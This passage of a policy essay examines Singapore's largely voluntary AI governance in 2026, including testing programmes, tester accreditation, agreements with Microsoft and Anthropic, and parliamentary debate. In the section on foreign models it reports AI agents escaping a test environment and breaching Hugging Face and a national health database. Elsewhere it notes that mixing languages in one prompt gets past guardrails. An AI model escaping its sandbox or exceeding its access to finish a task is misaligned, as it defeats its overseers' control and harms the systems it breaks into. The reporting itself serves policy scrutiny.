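These cases are good evidence that outside firms can test working applications in many industries and that the tests have to fit the use, but they are poor evidence of how safe AI applications in Singapore are. The companies volunteered, and a company that suspects its product is bad has little reason to invite a tester and publish a case study. The sandbox also selects applications from which IMDA can learn something new, so its sample would be unusual anyway. Because the scores are confidential, outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate even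 for the volunteers.

The cases also don't show whether testing reduces harm. To find out, someone would have to follow applications after deployment and compare tested ones with similar untested ones.

Confidentiality probably helps to recruit companies, and IMDA needs volunteers so that it can learn how to test. But confidentiality conflicts with Ong's 2021 aim of giving consumers proof, because a deployer can show its results to a customer privately while the public gets only a description of the method.

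### Accrediting the testers

Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, according to EDB (2026). The foundation's stated reason for the programme was that companies wanting an outside test have difficulty finding a competent tester when nobody has defined what a qualified testing firm is. On 14 October, Ng named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

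The foundation checks a firm's technical work against guidance such as the Starter Kit, and also reviews its track record, finances and capacity. Firms must also show a commitment to doing business in Singapore. They pay no fee, and accreditation lasts 12 months. It covers particular testing skills, so a firm qualified to test a chatbot for data leaks may not be qualified to test it for something else.

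Accreditation applies to the tester, not to the AI system. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that a test covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time. The test does not cover later updates, new risks or problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' software. Excluding updates is a serious limitation for a language model application whose supplier changes the underlying model every few months.

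The scheme is nevertheless a step beyond AI Verify, because an outside foundation now judges whether the testers are competent. That foundation has ties to the industry, however. Resaro, which it accredited, is a premier member, as are companies such as Google and Microsoft. There is no sign that this affected the decision, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, but buyers who rely on the accreditation should know about it.

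### Agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

Most of Singapore's programmes test what companies build with AI models. To test the most powerful models themselves, the government depends on the cooperation of foreign developers. On 12 June 2026, IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding to jointly develop ways of testing models, including how safely they operate in different languages, and to share good practices. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, reported that the two would also explore ways to give Singapore access to frontier models for testing.

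The agreement followed worldwide concern about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations, and IMDA said that such early access helps trusted partners strengthen their defences. Microsoft provides indirect access to such models. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading developer like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but said that it has its own model and offers many others through its cloud service.

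Anthropic signed a memorandum with the digital ministry on 14 October, pledging technical exchanges to evaluate its models for safety and security. Both agreements are plans for cooperation and provide no evidence about how safe any model is. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, said Singapore does not get priority access to the company's unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*). Singapore therefore has no assurance that it can test a new Anthropic model before it is released to the public.

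## Objections to the voluntary approach and Singapore's replies

Most of the objections start from the fact that Singapore's AI frameworks and testing programmes do not oblige companies to make their AI safe. The objections are about Singapore's policy or voluntary governance in general, not Ong. Ministers and government agencies have replied, but none of the replies is hers.

### Penalties and redress

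In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare AI policy in seven countries and the EU. They write that Singapore's approach "depends heavily on voluntary adoption", with no penalties of its own and no general means of redress for people harmed by AI. They also credit it with updating faster than legislation and with helping firms before there is any consensus on binding rules. In their view, a country can do well at making detailed recommendations without doing well at creating legal duties.

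The government replies that existing laws already address many AI risks, as MDDI (2026) told Parliament in a written answer on 7 July. For example, employers who use AI to hire must still meet the fair-employment requirements of the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, and the police can disrupt AI-enabled scams under the Online Criminal Harms Act. Yeong Zee Kin, chief executive of the Singapore Academy of Law, gave more examples in *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation*, a 2024 Straits Times commentary. Data protection law applies whenever an AI system uses personal data, the Penal Code covers sextortion with deepfakes, and makers of AI medical devices must meet specific requirements when they register them. For online harms, MDDI (2026) cited its codes of practice in February, along with the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which had not yet taken effect.

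Where existing law falls short, Singapore has passed narrow laws. In October 2024, Parliament banned deepfakes of election candidates about five weeks after the government introduced the bill. Lawmakers could move quickly because they could define the harm precisely, as realistic fake content showing a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, but nobody can yet define an unsafe AI agent that precisely.

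This reply answers the complaint about penalties better than the complaint about redress. Suppose hiring software rejects an applicant because of her race. She may have a legal claim, but she has to find out that software made the decision and that race affected it, and the guidance asking employers to tell her is voluntary. Alex Yeo, the MP whose question prompted the July answer, had also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions like this one, and the ministry did not commit to doing so.

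Governments also have options between guidance and fines. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, as Prabhakar and colleagues describe it, the government can request information from companies and publicly disclose noncompliance, but cannot fine them. A similar law in Singapore would place little burden on careful firms and would make it harder for less careful ones to stay quiet.

### Firms that do not volunteer

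Voluntary testing attracts companies that already care about safety. Lee Gang, chief executive of the AI development and hosting company ELGO AI, described the others in IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World*. Most providers "just develop and launch", he said, without monitoring or documentation, and "maybe one out of ten even asks how to evaluate properly". Lee uses IMDA's tools and was not attacking its policy. His figure is also one businessman's impression, not a survey. But IMDA went on to draw the critics' conclusion in its own voice, that "AI safety cannot rely on individual providers doing the right thing voluntarily". This is a surprising thing to read from an agency whose AI frameworks are voluntary. (The article quotes a director in Ong's group on another subject, but not Ong.)

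IMDA responds by treating assurance as infrastructure, with tools that are easy to find and that clients trust. Lee thinks this works for firms like his. Clients ask him how they can know an evaluation is credible, and he said AI Verify and IMDA "give that credibility". Testing can therefore help a careful firm win business, but this gives a careless firm no reason to test if its customers never ask.

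A better reply is that some customers will have to ask their suppliers about testing. In October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions. They include accountability for the risks of third-party AI, as Tan reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). A software company that wants to sell to banks will probably face questions about its testing, even if it cares little about the subject. But that pressure starts with a regulator that has power over the banks, so anyone who gives this reply concedes that voluntary demand was not enough. The reply also doesn't cover a small company that sells a chatbot directly to the public.

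Other evidence on uptake is thin. Thirty applications had gone through the assurance programme by May 2026, but participation was voluntary, so the count doesn't show what share of Singapore's deployers follow the frameworks. MDDI said in its July answer that guidelines not initially meant for compliance still give agencies "useful feedback" for future policy. But if that feedback comes mostly from careful firms, voluntary guidance will look more effective than it is. A survey of randomly chosen deployers would be a much better guide.

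### What a test can prove

A test shows how a system behaved on the inputs that testers tried, but a claim that the system is safe also covers inputs it has not yet received. Mohan Kankanhalli, who works with IMDA and directs the AI institute at the National University of Singapore, said in IMDA's article that people can get past a model's guardrails by switching languages within a single prompt, because training is uneven across languages. A chatbot that passes a safety test in English may therefore fail when someone mixes English with Malay. Datasets for testing this are scarce and take a long time to build. Kankanhalli was discussing evaluation in general, not arguing against voluntary rules.

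Lam Kwok Yan, whose Digital Trust Centre Ong helped to start, said the field needs a taxonomy of AI risks and a rigorous method for testing each type. Organisations often test a model's cultural and multilingual behaviour together and get misleading results. He would test whether the model's answers are culturally acceptable in a familiar language before testing other languages. A single word can also cause errors. In one reported case, a model reading a medical report took "collateral" in "collateral ligament" for a financial term, and all of its later analysis was wrong. Tests can miss such errors because a tester would need some luck to include the phrase.

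The government accepts that testing standards are immature and uses this as a reason to wait. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would mandate content filters and watermarks for high-risk tools, and how MDDI would audit models against the Model AI Governance Framework. The ministry answered that testing standards were "still developing" and that it would update its policies as the standards matured, but did not describe any audit.

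The EU's experience gives this reply some support. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the AI Act depends on unfinished technical standards to operate, and that the EU has revised the schedule for several of the Act's duties on high-risk systems. Singapore has avoided that problem by not setting deadlines.

However, this reply creates a difficulty for the voluntary approach, because the case for guidance depends on customers trusting test results. If tests are too immature for a regulator to enforce, they are also too immature for customers to rely on heavily. Companies can address this by making smaller claims. For example, a hospital can truthfully say that its summariser got certain facts right in a certain number of past reports. This is a much smaller claim than saying the summariser is safe, but it is still useful. Some safeguards, such as denying an agent access to payments, are also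 worthwhile with little testing.

Singapore is also trying to improve the tests. In April 2026, IMDA and the trade agency Enterprise Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). A common standard would make results easier to compare, but companies running the same test can still miss the same failure.

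### Foreign models and attacks from abroad

Singapore's programmes mostly test applications that companies deploy, but some of the worst failures start in models trained by foreign developers or in agents run overseas. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and Teo have both made points that support this objection. Wong said in October 2026 that what people know about the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones, comes from the developers, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Teo has called the developers' safeguards insufficient.

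Events in 2026 made the objection much harder to dismiss. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to complete a task. In September the Australian prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a national health database in June. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) reported both cases, along with failed attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reported that the Australian breach was the first known case of AI hacking a government network. Even if Australia had tested every AI application its agencies used, it could still have been exposed to an agent run by someone else. Teo told Parliament on 6 October that no Singapore agency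 had reported an attack of this kind.

Ong's main reply is that, because many AI incidents involve cyberthreats, Singapore has "no better alternative" to strengthening its own systems. The Cyber Security Agency has told organisations to patch vulnerabilities and watch their networks for unusual behaviour, and encourages them to use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. These measures are sensible whatever one thinks about regulation, because a patched system resists an attack whether or not the attacker's country has an AI law.

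A Singaporean statute would also have limited power over developers in California or Hangzhou, but that justifies making modest demands rather than none. Prabhakar and colleagues note that South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires certain foreign providers to have a representative in the country. South Korea is a larger market, so Singapore might find the same demand harder to make.

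Singapore has moved towards binding international rules for frontier models. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that countries must explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He called for rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on autonomous systems. That week Singapore also joined the EU and about 20 other countries in a declaration on frontier models. According to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026), the declaration calls for binding government oversight in place of corporate self-regulation. By supporting binding rules, Singapore concedes much of the critics' case. Balakrishnan said that rules "do not stop us or slow us down", extending Teo's argument about guardrails and trust to binding rules.

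An international agreement could reach developers whom Singapore cannot. But Balakrishnan also said it was too late to call for a halt, because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake, and both would make a strong treaty hard to negotiate. On 28 October, Wong proposed a smaller step in which interested countries would agree on categories of AI incident and securely exchange reports, including reports of near misses that existing reporting rules do not cover. They would learn what works "before considering a wider framework", which is the order Teo favours at home.

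### Working closely with industry

Officials who write standards together with companies may end up with standards that suit the companies. This old worry about regulators has some force at IMDA, which promotes the industries it regulates. MAS also works closely with companies. In July 2026 it joined financial institutions and fintech firms in publishing a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, which proposes a framework that Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes as "industry-developed". According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), IMDA is exploring with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google whether the internet's Domain Name System could be used to identify AI agents. Some of these companies sell domain services and would gain if the system were used this way.

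In Singapore's defence, the companies know a lot that officials need to learn, and the finance framework does not look soft. Its checkpoints verify and record what an agent proposes to do before it acts, to keep it within a set mandate and risk limits. Firms have tried the framework in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews. If the government stayed away, companies would write standards anyway. Visa and Google are already working on safeguards for agents that shop and pay, and each company could build a closed system that recognises only its own partners' agents. Tin Pei Ling, an MP, warned Parliament about such "walled gardens" in November.

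No company is known to have persuaded IMDA or MAS to weaken an AI standard, but outsiders would have trouble spotting such a case because most of these conversations are private. The agencies could make this easier by publishing companies' comments on each draft beside the changes that followed.

### How far the government moved in 2026

Most of the year's new measures and proposals create no legal duty for companies.

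| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| May | Talks on "nutrition labels" for consumer AI applications | Proposal, possibly voluntary at first |
| 20 July | Information card for chatbots | Voluntary |
| 17 September | Teo's call for safeguards like civil aviation's | No rule announced |
| 6 and 7 October | Study of stronger safeguards for high-risk uses | Under review |
| 7 October | MAS guidelines on AI risk | Supervisory expectations, effective October 2027 |
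| 28 October | Wong's incident-reporting pilot | Proposal to other countries |
| 4 November | Reply on identifying AI agents | No new duty; a registry remains possible |

The labels would tell consumers what an AI product is for and where its limits are. In an interview carried by Malay Mail (2026), Teo told Reuters in May that "we may start with a voluntary framework" and see how effective the labels are "before deciding to take the next step". Earlier that month, Cassandra Lee, an MP, asked whether the ministry would make safeguards such as age checks mandatory alongside the labels. MDDI (2026) replied that it was still consulting companies, and that the labels would complement baseline standards such as the age checks for app stores that took effect on 1 April.

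IMDA's chatbot guidelines followed in July. The card sets out a chatbot's capabilities, limitations, safety measures, data practices and complaint channels, and is voluntary, according to MLex's *Singapore issues transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026). Synapxe's *new transparency guidelines for genAI chatbots* reports that Teo compared it to a medicine label. The comparison describes the card's contents well, but medicine labels are mandatory. The companies linked to the launch include Google, Meta, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, which have reputations to protect and are not the providers that worried Lee Gang.

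Teo's September call for safeguards like those in civil aviation was a smaller change than it sounded. She wrote in the same post that the safeguards need more research and testing and that "this takes time", as Lee reported. The measures she listed were AI Verify, the AI Safety Institute and the voluntary frameworks. But over the years she has compared AI to cars, medicines and aircraft, which governments regulate heavily, and she seems to expect that AI will eventually be heavily regulated too.

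The October study of high-risk uses, reported in CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026), could matter more. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament the next day that existing guidelines and regulations apply to AI agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. Tan said regulators were already working with operators of critical infrastructure on the safeguards they need, "whether voluntary or not". However, MDDI had used almost the same words to describe its review in an earlier reply, so the October announcement was less new than it looked.

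The MAS guidelines come closest to binding rules. They take effect on 7 October 2027 and let each institution match its measures to its risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) describes them as expectations that firms "must meet". Breaking an MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can consider a breach when it judges an institution's risk. A bank that depends on its regulator's good opinion is therefore unlikely to treat the guidelines as optional. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

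The November reply on agents was more cautious. Tin had proposed a national registry through which anyone could verify an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do. Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, supported the aim, but said the government would first work with industry, build on emerging standards and, in AsiaOne's paraphrase, assess whether a registry "may eventually be needed". GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building an internal registry that records which official is responsible for each public-sector agent, so the public sector will try out the idea before anyone asks companies to adopt it.

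All of this follows the approach Teo set out in 2024, in which guidance and testing come first and law follows once there is evidence for it. Yeo quoted the promise to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective" from MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), dated 20 May. But the government has not said what evidence would be enough. Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked in May what would trigger a move from the voluntary agentic framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would keep monitoring them. The July answer listed three general considerations: how a company deploys the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. When Cai asked in August about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July answer.

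A policy of legislating when necessary is hard to fault if nobody has said what would make a law necessary, and critics can reasonably suspect that the government will keep putting one off. The government could easily address this by announcing a test in advance. For example, it could promise to make the chatbot card compulsory if fewer than half of the consumer chatbots in Singapore carry one after two years.
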